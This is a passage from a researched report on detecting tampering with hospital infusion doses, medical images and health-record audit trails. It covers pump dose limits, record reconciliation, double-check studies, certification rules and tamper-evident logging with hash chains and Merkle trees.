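If *d* is 5%, a figure invented for illustration, ten incidents would all go unreported about 60% of the time. After about 60 incidents, a complete lack of reports would be surprising, with a probability below 5%. If hospitals recognised half of all incidents, five would be enough. The formula treats incidents as separate events, so it does not apply to a simultaneous attack on every monitor in a hospital, which staff would be far more likely to notice.

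Such statements can also go out of date. In November 2023, Medtronic knew of no cyberattacks related to the Mirth flaws. In May 2024, CISA added a critical flaw in Mirth to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Critical NextGen Healthcare Mirth Connect Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation*. That month, the Singapore government told users to update immediately. This does not mean that Medtronic's customers were attacked or that anyone altered a clinical message.

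More recent evidence comes from OpenEMR, a free health-record program that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. The security company VulnCheck ran decoy copies of it on the internet. Starks (2026), in *Attackers move swiftly to exploit flaws in OpenEMR*, reports that attackers began exploiting newly published flaws within 24 hours. VulnCheck described attacks on eight flaws in November, yet CISA's catalogue listed no OpenEMR flaws at the end of that month. Few clinics can watch their own systems as closely as the owner of a decoy, who records every visit and knows that each one is suspicious because a decoy has no legitimate users.

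Still, attacks on doses are probably rare. Most known attackers of hospitals have wanted money or disruption, and quietly changing a dose gives a criminal nothing to ransom. The FDA's examples of harm from cyberattacks fit this pattern. They include the WannaCry ransomware, which affected hospitals around the world, and a 2020 ransomware attack on a German hospital that forced patients to go elsewhere. Somebody who wants to hurt a particular patient may have much simpler means, as Cullen did with an ordinary nurse's account.

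This argument from motive is stronger than the lack of official reports, but it also relies on known attacks, and extortion is more likely to become known because extortionists announce themselves. The people who broke into the OpenEMR decoys were after database passwords and lasting access, most likely for theft or extortion, given past attacks. But the decoys had no real patients, so they can't show what the intruders would have done in a working clinic. It seems reasonable to conclude that outsiders have not used these flaws to tamper with treatment on a large scale, but the absence of reports is weak evidence that they haven't made small, isolated changes.

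### What the FDA asks of new devices

Better records would make the lack of reported incidents more informative. In February 2026 the FDA issued the latest version of its recommendations to manufacturers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026). The changes from the June 2025 version were minor and mostly aligned the text with a new rule on manufacturers' quality systems, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026).

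In the guidance's section on detection and logging, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the FDA wants devices to detect successful and suspected intrusions during normal use, record them with timestamps, and make it possible to act on them. Its examples of events to log are configuration changes, login attempts, network anomalies and unusual traffic. Manufacturers should provide a secure way to store the logs off the device, where a fault or an intruder on the device is less likely to destroy them. They should also document where the logs are, how long-term storage works, when the device overwrites old entries, and how automated monitoring software can read the logs.

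Devices should notify users of abnormal behaviour, including behaviour that might come from a security breach. Deciding what the device should do next is harder, and the FDA asks manufacturers to weigh benefits and risks before they let a security event affect a device's normal functions. For example, a pump that stopped at every suspicious login could deprive a patient of a drug that keeps their blood pressure up.

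These are recommendations, and the FDA states that "should" means suggested, not required. The law is stricter on some other points. Since March 2023, manufacturers seeking authorisation for a device that can connect to the internet have had to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after it goes on sale. Neither the guidance nor the law adds logs to pumps that hospitals bought years ago.

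The FDA also distinguishes between integrity and validity. Cryptographic checks can show that nobody altered a message on its way to a device, but not that its contents were correct when it was sent. Its guidance therefore recommends that devices also check, where appropriate, whether incoming values fall within safe limits. These limits catch gross errors, but a clinician still has to judge whether a permitted dose suits the patient.

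## Would a pump, its logs or the staff at the bedside reveal a changed dose?

Before an infusion starts, a smart pump compares the programmed dose with soft and hard limits in the hospital's drug library. If the dose is beyond a soft limit, which marks the edge of usual practice, the pump shows a warning that the nurse can override. If the dose is beyond a hard limit, which marks the edge of what the hospital considers safe, the nurse has to cancel the infusion or enter a different dose. Some pumps also warn when a nurse raises or lowers a dose by more than a set percentage. The US pump manufacturer ICU Medical (2025) advertises that its pumps give this warning even when the new dose is within both limits.

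### What dose limits catch

Hard limits stop some very large errors. Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019), in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, analysed more than 370,000 infusion starts in a newborn intensive care unit in Cincinnati between 2014 and 2016. The pumps blocked 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum, some at 7 to 29 times the permitted dose. Of the 20 attempts the researchers examined individually, 15 were real discrepancies and the other 5 were probably nurses raising the rate to fill the tubing sooner.

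The drug library's limits have to be wide because one entry serves every patient on the ward who might need the drug. Suppose patients need between 2 and 30 units an hour, and the hospital sets the hard maximum at 40. A nurse who types 100 instead of 10 cannot start the infusion. But the library does not contain the physician's order for each patient, so the limits cannot test whether the pump is following that order.

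Hospitals also design the limits to catch mistakes. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* tested a neonatal unit's limits on cases drawn from the hospital's own reports of wrong infusion rates. This is a sensible way to prevent errors that have happened before, but the cases did not include deliberate attempts to get a wrong dose past the limits.

Tighter limits would catch more changed doses but also produce more warnings, and nurses already dismiss most of the ones they get. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, studied 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions, all on one type of pump, from 2014 to 2020. They work for Baxter, which makes pumps. The pumps issued about one alert for every three infusions. Nurses overrode 92.9% of the soft-limit warnings and 97.8% of the warnings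 about large changes in rate. Hard limits accounted for 68% of the alerts that led a nurse to reprogram the pump, partly because nurses can't override them.

Many of those overrides were probably correct, since nurses often raise a dose on purpose until the patient responds. The data don't record why nurses overrode the warnings, so we can't tell how many overrides were mistakes. Warnings also cluster in particular patients. In one month, a single patient accounted for 75% of all alerts in the Cincinnati unit. A nurse who has dismissed dozens of warnings for the same baby may not read the next one closely.

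The limits have no effect if the nurse bypasses the library. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) attributes frequent pump errors to staff who do not switch on the dose checks, choose the wrong library entry or override serious alerts. Nurses ran about 4% of infusions without the library in the Baxter data and 13% in the Cincinnati unit. The Cincinnati nurses bypassed it because it included too few of the fluids they used.

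The software that enforces dose limits can also fail. In April 2025, ICU Medical began correcting 1,701 of its Plum Duo pumps after its own tests showed that the maximum-dose alert might not appear in some circumstances, according to RecallCheck's *ICU Medical Plum Duo*, a copy of the recall notice.

### Comparing five records of one infusion

A hospital has to compare records to find out whether the patient received what the physician ordered. Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more different sources. An infusion leaves up to five records, but some of them may come from the same source, and comparing those with each other would not meet this definition.

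Take the order for 10 units an hour again, with invented numbers for the rest. Six hours after the infusion started, the records look like this:

| Record | Where it comes from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Order | EHR | 10 units an hour |
| Dispensed product | Pharmacy | 100 units in a 100 mL bag |
| Programmed rate | Pump settings | 10 mL an hour |
| Logged delivery | Pump log | 60 mL in six hours |
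| Measured volume | Scale at the bedside | 28 mL left in the bag |

The pharmacy's label names the right drug and patient, and a strength that suits the order. This match shows that the pharmacy meant to prepare what was ordered, but not that the bag contains what the label lists, unless staff also weighed or tested the mixture. If somebody had changed the order before the pharmacist read it, the label would match the changed order.

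The product's concentration multiplied by the pump's programmed rate gives the dose, which can be compared with the order. For example, 1 unit per mL at 10 mL an hour gives the ordered 10 units an hour. This check would expose a pump set for a bag of a different strength. But where the EHR fills in the pump's settings, checking them against the order largely compares the EHR with itself.

*Programmed rate and logged delivery.* Six hours at 10 mL an hour makes 60 mL, and the log shows 60. Had the nurse changed the rate along the way, the investigator would add up the separate periods, multiplying each rate *r* by the time *t* for which it ran:

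volume left = starting volume − (*r*₁*t*₁ + *r*₂*t*₂ + …).

This step can reveal pauses and rate changes that nobody charted. The pumps in the Cincinnati unit recorded the date and time of every action, along with the drug, concentration, rate, any alerts and the patient's record number. But the settings and the log both come from the pump, so a match between them shows only that the pump's data are consistent.

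*Logged delivery and measured volume.* The log shows that 60 mL has left a 100 mL bag, so 40 mL should remain. The nurse finds 28 mL, which means 72 mL has left. If all of it reached the patient and the label is right, the patient received an average of 12 units an hour, a fifth more than the 10 ordered and logged.

The disagreement shows that at least one record is wrong or incomplete, but not which one or why. The pharmacy may have overfilled the bag, someone may have spilled fluid or used it to fill new tubing, or the pump may be worn, badly calibrated or deliberately altered. The hospital also has to know how much such measurements normally vary. If earlier infusions on properly working pumps ended within 4 mL of the expected volume, a gap of 12 mL needs an explanation.

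A technician can narrow down the causes by taking the pump out of use, saving its log and running the pump into a measuring cylinder. If the cylinder collects 12 mL for every 10 mL in the log, the fault is in the pump, and the technician can then compare its software and calibration with the manufacturer's. If the volumes match, the technician looks again at the bag and the tubing. Even if the software has been altered, the hospital would not know from this who altered it or whether they meant to.

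The scale provides the strongest evidence in this example because its reading does not pass through the pump's software. A fault or a deliberate change in that software could affect both the flow and the log, and then the order, label, settings and log would all agree while the patient received a different dose. But the scale measures only volume, so it cannot detect a bag mixed at the wrong strength. To detect that, the laboratory has to test the remaining fluid or the patient's blood, as it did when the Somerset pharmacist was trying to explain the collapses there.

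Weighing every bag would take a lot of nursing time, so a hospital could weigh a random sample instead, along with the bag of any patient who responds unexpectedly to the drug.

Missing records need the same care as conflicting ones. In the Cincinnati unit, recorded infusion starts fell from about 137,000 in 2014 to 85,000 in 2015. Melton and colleagues attribute the drop to a data-transmission problem during a system update, which lasted from August to December. A hospital that compared its orders with its pump records would notice such a gap within days, and would then have to find out whether a failed transmission or something worse, such as tampering, had caused it.

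### Controlling changes to the drug library and the pump's software

A single edit to the drug library can change the limits on every pump in a hospital, so one pharmacist normally drafts the change and a second person reviews and approves it before the pumps receive it. The library in the Cincinnati unit covered 158 medicines, and staff updated it four or five times a year.

A reviewer can't reliably find three new entries by rereading all 158, so drug library software lists the differences between the draft and the previous version. The reviewer can then match each difference to the request that led to it. A difference without a request is either a mistake or tampering, and the reviewer should withhold approval in either case.

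A digital signature then protects the approved version. The signer's computer uses a secret key to calculate a code from the file's contents. The pump checks the code with a matching public key and can reject the file if even one character has changed since signing. Manufacturers can protect firmware, the software built into the pump, in the same way, and a hospital can compare the firmware on each pump with the version the manufacturer released. But if the reviewer overlooked a wrong limit, the signature will still be valid and the pump will accept the limit.

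The arrangement therefore depends on whether the reviewer sees the changes. In November 2025, that step failed in LifeShield, the program pharmacists use to manage the libraries for ICU Medical's pumps. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall LifeShield Infusion Safety Software Suite* (2025), the Change Summary, which lists the differences for the reviewer, stopped working as expected after some hospitals moved their libraries to a new version of the program. If pharmacists did not check the changes another way, pumps might deliver too much or too little of a drug, or take longer to set up.

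The recall affected seven customers. ICU Medical told them to use the library's version history, read the full library reports or assess each change individually in the program. The company was still developing a software correction. The FDA attributes the problem to a change in the software's design, so this was a malfunction. The agency does not mention any injury.

The FDA does not explain whether the summary failed visibly or left out some of the changes. The difference matters because a pharmacist who sees a short, plausible list has no reason to look elsewhere, as they would if the page were blank.

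Six months earlier, the same program had failed at the approval step. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall LifeShield* (2025) reports that an unauthorised user could bypass the program's identity check, then modify and approve a drug library. ICU Medical advised its 15 affected customers to make sure staff logged off before leaving a workstation. So within one year, hospitals had reason to doubt both the program's list of changes and its confirmation of who had approved them. A second reviewer using the same program would have been exposed to the same faults.

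Hospitals can make the review less dependent on one program. LifeShield can export a library as an ordinary file, and a pharmacist could compare the old and new exports with separate software. Staff could also keep a set of test doses like those in the neonatal study and enter them on a spare pump after every update. If a dose that used to trigger a hard stop no longer does, the limit has changed, even if the summary doesn't show it.

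### Would a second nurse notice?

Many hospitals require two nurses to check the dose of a high-risk drug. Safety organisations recommend that the second nurse work through the drug, dose and settings before hearing the first nurse's answer.

Nurses rarely double-check doses independently. Westbrook, Li and colleagues had observers follow 298 nurses in an Australian children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, 2020). Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses complied in most cases, but only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that might influence the second.

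The required double checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Errors were less likely when nurses double-checked a dose without having to (odds ratio 0.71). Perhaps nurses took more care over checks they chose to make, but the study was observational, so it can't confirm this. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average.

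A randomised trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), tested double checking in which the second check was truly independent. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through simulated medication rounds with planted errors. Nurses checking alone found 66.3% of the errors, and pairs checking independently found 77.7%.

The gain is smaller than it would be if the two nurses' misses were unrelated. If each missed about a third of the errors, both would then miss only about a ninth, for a detection rate near 89%. Some errors may be hard for everybody to see, which would explain part of the shortfall. The trial also found evidence that nurses tried less hard when they knew a colleague would check after them. This effect was strongest among nurses with less than five years' experience, whose detection rate did not improve significantly with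 a second check. The rate for more experienced nurses rose from 63.2% to 82.5%.

Other studies also found weaknesses in staff checks. In an earlier randomised simulation, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), two nurses caught more errors than one but still missed many. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review, describes checks that are inconsistent and often not independent. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for hospital staff, only 55% of participants noticed that a drug had the wrong strength or form, and the median participant carried out one of the seven steps of the double check.

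A double check mostly compares the drug and the pump with the order, so two careful nurses may confirm an order that is wrong. Noticing that an order makes no sense for the patient takes clinical judgement, which Pfeiffer separates from checking in the strict sense. Hospitals set aside time for that judgement mainly in the pharmacist's review.

### Clinicians who did not suspect the device

Clinicians may treat a patient well without realizing that a device caused the harm. In *Clinical Cybersecurity Training Through Novel High-Fidelity Simulations* (2019), Dameff, Selzer and colleagues put three emergency physicians through one simulation each. In each simulation, a compromised infusion pump, insulin pump or implanted defibrillator had caused or worsened the patient's condition, and everyone on the team except the physician knew this.

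All three physicians eventually gave the right treatment, but none identified the device as a possible cause. They had not heard of the flaws in these devices, although the FDA had publicly warned about infusion pumps. "Assessment of the technology we use is not even on my radar," one of them told the researchers. The physician in the infusion pump case would have used the same kind of pump for the next patient. As the researchers point out, three people are far too few to estimate a detection rate. Still, the simulations took place at a conference on patient safety and cybersecurity, where one might expect physicians to be more suspicious than usual.

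*Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment* (Willing, Dresen and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger simulation with 20 intensive care nurses in Germany, who believed the study was about improving workflows. The monitors of three patients showed dangerously low blood pressure, one after another, while the patients, played by actors, said they felt fine. Then all six monitors on the ward showed dangerously low blood pressure at the same time.

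No nurse rejected the readings while the alarms came one patient at a time. When all six monitors sounded, 12 of the 20 nurses concluded that the equipment was wrong. Of the other eight, four stopped acting because they were uncertain and frustrated, and four gave treatment that would have harmed a real patient. The 12 had talked more with the patients and their colleague, spent more time at the central monitor, where they could see all the patients' readings together, and made more use of equipment outside the monitoring system, such as a manual blood pressure cuff.

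A detection rate of 60% is probably higher than a hospital could expect in practice, because the false readings were extreme and contradicted what the patients said, and the colleague, who was part of the experiment, dropped hints. But nurses on a real ward have more than a few minutes and can call a technician.

Straw, Dobbin and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation-based research for digital health pathologies*, also found that clinicians seldom suspected technology. They ran simulations with 14 staff and students at three British hospitals. The scenarios included a software failure and a hardware failure in implanted devices, neither deliberate. Participants felt less confident about the software failure. One explained that a hardware fault is easier to spot because it shows up on a scan. Another recalled a real case in which a ventilator broke and the team took an hour to work out what was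 wrong.

### Radiologists and altered scans

Medical images provide a cleaner test of whether experts can see tampering, because the experts look directly at the altered data. In *CT-GAN* (2019), three radiologists with two, five and seven years' experience diagnosed 80 lung scans without knowing that the researchers had added a fake cancer to 30 of them and removed a real one from another 30.

The radiologists made one mistake in 60 readings of the unaltered scans. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings where the researchers had added it, and in only 9 of 90 where the researchers had removed it. When asked afterwards, one radiologist mentioned some image noise near one of the removals, and nobody reported anything else unusual.

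The researchers then told the radiologists about the tampering and gave them 20 more scans. Accuracy was 61% for added cancers and 39% for removed ones. The radiologists also judged some genuine findings to be fake. The warning helped a little with added cancers, where there was something on the scan to examine.

Two studies from 2026 had similar results, though neither is a strict replication, because both used X-rays instead of CT scans and many of the fakes did not start from a real patient's image. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test of 17 radiologists from six countries with 264 images, half of them fake. Before they knew the purpose of the study, only 41% of the radiologists spontaneously identified AI-generated images. Once they knew, they told real from fake with a mean accuracy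 of 75%, and years of experience made no difference.

In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four radiologists to judge whether each chest X-ray was real. The AI had based half of the fakes on real patients' normal X-rays, which is closer to tampering with an existing image. Overall, the radiologists identified 45.0% of the fakes and accepted 92.4% of the real images. These rates would be of little use for screening. Among 1,000 X-rays with a single fake, a radiologist would wrongly flag about 76 real images and have a 45% chance of flagging the fake. The radiologists did better when they saw a fake they had missed beside a real image, but they then knew that one of the two was fake.

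A hospital can get a much firmer answer if the scanner signs each image as it creates it. The viewing program can then detect any later change, however convincing the picture looks. RSNA recommends such signatures, linked to the technologist who took the image. The standard file format for medical images already supported them in 2019, but *CT-GAN* reports no observed use of them in any hospital's image archive.

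## How must an audit trail be built to reveal alteration?

A scanner can sign an image once because nobody has a good reason to edit it afterwards, but clinicians add to and correct a patient's chart all day, so a hospital can't treat every change as suspicious. The hospital needs an audit trail that is detailed enough for an investigator to judge each change later and that reveals any edits to the trail itself.

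Suppose the physician who ordered the infusion at 10 units an hour raises it to 12. With invented details, a useful entry for that change would look like this:

| Field | Example | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| User | Physician A | Find the person and their other entries |
| Patient | Patient 4471 | Check whether the user was treating this patient |
| Action | Change to an active order | Separate edits from views |
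| Old value | 10 units an hour | Measure the change |
| New value | 12 units an hour | Compare with the pump log |
| Time saved | 14:05, from the server's clock | Put events in order |
| Time stated | 14:00, typed by the user | Find late or backdated entries |
| Device | Workstation 12, Ward 3 | Compare with where the user was |
| Reason | Blood pressure still low | Compare with the monitor's readings |

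The entry records both when the event happened and when it was written up, because clinicians often write up events late. In Shipman's case, the gap between the two times exposed a false history. Without the old value, the entry would show that the physician changed the dose, but not whether the change was by a fifth or tenfold. The "reason" field is the least reliable because the user writes it and can lie, but it gives others an explanation to test, in this case against the blood pressure readings from before 14:05. Hospitals have to ask for reasons sparingly, because a nurse who must justify fifty routine entries a shift will soon type anything the form accepts.

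### Access logs and version histories

An access log records who opened which part of a chart and when. Privacy investigators need this information, and an access log helped expose Cullen. But the log does not record what the chart contained. For example, it can show that Physician A opened the medication list at 14:04 and changed something a minute later, without showing the dose.

A version history keeps every earlier value with the time at which the system saved it. If an item had the values *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ and so on, saved at times *t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃, then its value at any moment *t* is

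*v*ₖ, where *t*ₖ ≤ *t* < *t*ₖ₊₁.

Software that applies this rule to every item can rebuild the whole chart as it stood at *t*. Suppose an order was for 10 units an hour from 09:00 and 12 from 14:05, and a colleague changed it back to 10 at 15:30. The current chart shows 10, so a pharmacist who prepared a bag at 14:30 for a rate of 12 would seem to have made a mistake. An investigator who rebuilt the chart for 14:30 would see that the order was for 12 at that time.

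The two kinds of log are most useful together. If the 12 was wrong, the version history shows that it was in place from 14:05 to 15:30, and the access log shows who opened the order during that time and may have acted on it. FHIR, the standard for exchanging health records, similarly has one type of record for security events such as access and another for how a piece of data reached its present form.

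The decision-support rules and drug lists in force on a given day also affect what a clinician sees, so they need version histories too. The Boston investigators had no version history for the lead-screening rule, so they had to use backup tapes to see an old version.

### What US certification requires of the software

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a voluntary certification programme for EHR software. ONC's *Auditable events and tamper-resistance* sets out the programme's audit trail criterion, 170.315(d)(2), with official guidance. The criterion bases the log's content on parts of ASTM E2147-18, a 2018 standard for audit logs in health information systems. The log must cover additions, deletions, changes, searches, printing and copying, and ONC wants enough detail to support "the forensic reconstruction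 of the sequence of changes to a patient's chart".

An investigator can put events in order only if the systems' clocks agree. If the EHR's clock runs five minutes ahead of the drug cabinet's, a nurse who followed a new order promptly can seem to have taken the drug before the physician ordered it. The criterion therefore requires software to synchronise its clock using the Network Time Protocol, the usual way for computers to get the time over a network. This helps with reconciliation only if the cabinets and pumps, which EHR certification does not cover, also keep accurate time.

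The log also has to record changes to users' privileges, such as a new account, a new role or the removal of a permission. Otherwise an investigator might see that an edit was within the user's permissions without seeing that somebody had granted those permissions that morning.

Several requirements protect the log itself. Logging must be on by default, and only a limited set of users may be able to turn it off. The software must record when they do. It must not be able to change, overwrite or delete log entries, and it must detect alterations made outside its control, for instance through the computer's operating system. ONC encourages developers to detect alterations with hashing, which is explained below.

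The criterion does not stop a hospital from purging logs after the legal retention period. That can matter, since the Cullen investigation depended on cabinet data more than two months old.

Hospitals once had much more freedom to interfere with their logs. In HHS OIG's *Fraud Safeguards in Electronic Health Records*, an interview from the early years of federal subsidies for EHRs, an analyst from the health department's inspector general reported that nearly half of hospitals could delete their audit logs and a third could disable them. Those figures do not describe hospitals today. The analyst also said that most hospitals did not analyse their logs for signs of fraudulent billing, a problem that better software can't fix.

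### How coarse can a certified log be?

ONC's guidance requires less detail than the phrase "forensic reconstruction" suggests. ONC says a log need only record that a user accessed a patient's medication list, not which drug was involved. The guidance quotes the ASTM standard, which calls for enough detail to determine whether somebody has accessed data with special confidentiality protection. That level of detail suits a privacy investigation but does little to reveal a changed dose.

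Under the guidance, the log must also state the type of action for changes and deletions and let a reader identify both the original and the modified data, through either a description or a pointer (a link to the earlier version). Developers do not have to demonstrate during testing that anyone can open the original.

So a certified log might record only that Physician A changed the medication list at 14:05, with a link to the previous list. An investigator can then recover the 10 only if the linked version still exists and is unaltered. The criterion explicitly protects the actions recorded in the log. A hospital should ask its supplier whether the linked versions have the same protection.

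A hospital should probably also test the audit log itself. Since September 2017, developers have met the certification criterion by declaring that their software conforms, and the certifying body verifies that they have made the declaration. After the Practice Fusion case, hospitals have reason not to rely on that declaration alone. A hospital could change an order several times for a fictitious patient in a test system, then ask someone who did not see the changes to reconstruct them from the log.

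### Did deregulation remove the criterion?

The criterion was nearly removed in 2026. In December 2025 the health department proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. ONC's presentation *HTI-5 Proposed Rule* (2026) lists 170.315(d)(2) for removal as soon as the final rule took effect, along with the criteria for audit reports, amendments and integrity. *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, by the law firm Reed Smith, summarises the government's argument that certification no longer needed to require these functions because they were already widely available in software.

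The final rule is narrower, removing 14 criteria and revising seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The department dropped its plan to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria after most commenters objected, according to an investor newsletter (Gayed, 2026, *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*). A trade press article also reports that regulators preserved the foundational privacy and security requirements (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The audit criterion therefore survives. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's review for Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

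Gayed notes that the news outlet STAT described the same rule as removing 14 security, privacy and transparency requirements, which sounds like the opposite. The descriptions may differ partly because of how the requirements are labeled. The table of contents in the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), lists some security functions, such as security tags on care summaries, under care coordination rather than privacy and security.

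Healthcare providers had objected that the removal would "shift burden to healthcare providers to verify the existence of the capabilities". Small and rural providers worried most, because they have little power to negotiate such features into a contract. Their concern seems well founded for audit trails. A clinic notices within a day if its EHR can't send prescriptions, but it may not discover that a log is missing old values until it needs to investigate.

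### What the law requires of hospitals

Certification applies to software, but hospitals have their own duties under the Security Rule, which the health department issued in 2003 under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The rule's audit clause requires hospitals to have mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems holding electronic patient data, and another clause requires them to review audit logs and access reports regularly. The integrity clause requires them to protect the data from improper alteration or destruction.

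An accompanying provision calls for electronic checks that nobody has altered or destroyed data without authority. It is "addressable", so a hospital may document why the measure is not reasonable in its circumstances and adopt a suitable alternative. The rule also doesn't specify how often "regular" reviews must happen or what reviewers should look for. A hospital could review its log every month to catch staff opening celebrities' charts, but never compare a changed dose with the patient's condition.

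A proposed revision, published in January 2025, would add requirements such as encryption, annual penetration tests and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Of these, multifactor authentication matters most for the audit trail because it makes the name in the user field more reliable. Regulators have moved the projected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports nearly 5,000 comments on the proposal and a letter in which more than 100 health systems and other provider organisations asked the government to withdraw it, partly because of the cost. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects the department to adopt only some of the proposals and notes that the new date is only a projection.

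The European Union regulates the software more directly. Its regulation on the European Health Data Space, adopted in 2025, will require EHR systems to include a logging component. The first of these requirements are due to apply in 2029. For each access, the log must record who saw the data, which categories of data they saw, when they saw it and where the data came from. Like the US guidance, this minimum is coarse, and it covers access more than alteration. The British government's standard for family doctors' systems at the time of the Shipman trial was stricter about alteration than either, since it covered every change and deletion.

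### Linking entries in a hash chain

Even a log with all the right fields is worthless if somebody can edit it unnoticed. A hash function, written H, helps reveal such edits by turning data of any length into a short code of fixed length. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit code, and changing one character of the input gives a very different code. It is designed to make finding two inputs with the same code practically impossible.

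In a hash chain, the code for each entry depends on the entry and on the code before it. If *e*ᵢ is the *i*-th entry and *h*ᵢ its code, then

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ).

Haber and Stornetta proposed linking records this way in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991) so that no one could backdate a document, even with help from the service that issued the time stamps.

SHA-256 is too laborious to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy version that multiplies the previous code by 37, adds 11 times the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. It offers no security, but it links the entries in the same way. The chain starts from 500, and the three entries are successive doses in units per hour.

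| Entry | Dose | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 37 × 500 + 11 × 10 = 18,610 | 610 |
| 2 | 15 | 37 × 610 + 11 × 15 = 22,735 | 735 |
| 3 | 12 | 37 × 735 + 11 × 12 = 27,327 | 327 |

Now somebody changes the second dose in the log from 15 to 14. A checking program recalculates the code for that entry as 37 × 610 + 11 × 14 = 22,724, which gives 724 where the log has 735. The third code becomes 37 × 724 + 11 × 12 = 26,920, which gives 920 instead of 327, although nobody changed the third entry. With a real hash function, a change to any entry likewise alters every later code.

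The check works only if the program can compare its result with a code that the tamperer could not replace. If every code is stored in the same database as the entries, anyone who controls that database can change both. If someone else keeps a copy of the original code, 327, comparing it with the result reveals the alteration, because the altered log no longer produces that code.

Outside copies also help to date and locate an alteration. If the copy taken after entry 1 still matches and the one taken after entry 3 does not, the alteration affects entry 2 or 3. Each copy should include the number of entries, so that the hospital can tell if the most recent entries are missing. These copies can't recover the original dose, so the hospital also needs a backup of the log itself.

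Schneier and Kelsey added another protection in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998). The computer that keeps the log uses a secret key to compute an authentication code for each entry, then derives a new key and erases the old one. An intruder who takes over the computer on Friday finds only Friday's key and can't forge the codes for Thursday's entries. The hospital can still rely on the log up to the break-in, but not on anything the computer wrote afterwards.

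### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

A program checking one entry against the end of a long chain has to process every later entry. A busy hospital may log millions of events, and showing them all to a court or a patient would expose other people's data. Ralph Merkle described a more efficient arrangement in *A Digital Signature Based on a Conventional Encryption Function* (1987).

In a Merkle tree, the program hashes each entry, then hashes the codes in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single code remains. This is the root. For four entries with codes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*,

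root = H(H(*a*, *b*), H(*c*, *d*)).

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the hospital provides the entry and two codes, *d* and H(*a*, *b*). The checker hashes the entry to get *c*, combines it with *d*, combines the result with H(*a*, *b*), and compares the outcome with the root. If one character of the entry has changed, the outcome will not match the root.

Each doubling of the log adds one code to the proof, so a log of *n* entries needs about log₂(*n*) codes. For 1,048,576 entries, that is 20 codes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that a classic hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that a log of 80 million events contains a particular event, while the paper's tree needs three kilobytes.

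The other patients' entries stay private because the checker receives only codes. But if an entry could have only a few possible values, someone could hash each of them and see which one matched the code. Designers prevent this by adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing it.

Like the last code in a chain, the root has to be copied outside the hospital. A hospital could sign the root every hour and send it to witnesses, such as another hospital, a regulator and an archive. Each witness would store only a few dozen bytes at a time and would learn nothing about any patient. Shorter intervals are better because an outside copy can't protect an entry until the root that covers it has been sent. The witnesses should also compare the roots they receive, in case someone at the hospital sends them different ones. From 1995, Haber and Stornetta's company, Surety, published a code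 each week in *The New York Times*, whose printed copies nobody could easily alter.

Website security already relies on public logs of this kind. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) sets out the design for logging the certificates that browsers use to check they have reached the right site. Such a log can also prove that today's version begins with an unchanged copy of yesterday's. A hospital's witnesses could ask for the same proof.

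A witness who holds only root hashes can show that data have changed or gone missing but can't recover them. Recovery requires someone outside the hospital to keep a full copy, as the cabinet manufacturer did in the Cullen case. A hospital would do well to have both a witness and an outside copy for its most important logs.

### What an intact log cannot prove

A tamper-evident log can show that an entry has not changed since the system recorded it, but not that the entry was true. If a nurse charts a dose that nobody gave, the log will preserve the false entry, and an investigator may trust it too much because it passes the cryptographic check. Investigators can detect the false entry only by comparing it with a record from outside the EHR, such as the stock count.

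The log also can't show who was at the keyboard. An entry naming Physician A means that somebody used Physician A's account, perhaps on a workstation the physician had left without logging off. A second proof of identity, staff rosters and door records narrow the possibilities, but a cryptographic signature proves only that a person or program used the signing key. Under the certification criterion, ONC counts a software program or service as a possible user, so the account may not belong to a person.

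The log can also miss changes entirely. The certification criterion covers actions that users start within the EHR's own interface, so a change made some other way may leave no entry. Hospitals can look for such changes by rebuilding the chart from its version history and comparing the result with the live chart. If the last recorded dose is 12 and the live order shows 14, something changed the order without leaving the usual record. The mismatch shows which order to investigate, though the cause may be a software fault rather than tampering.

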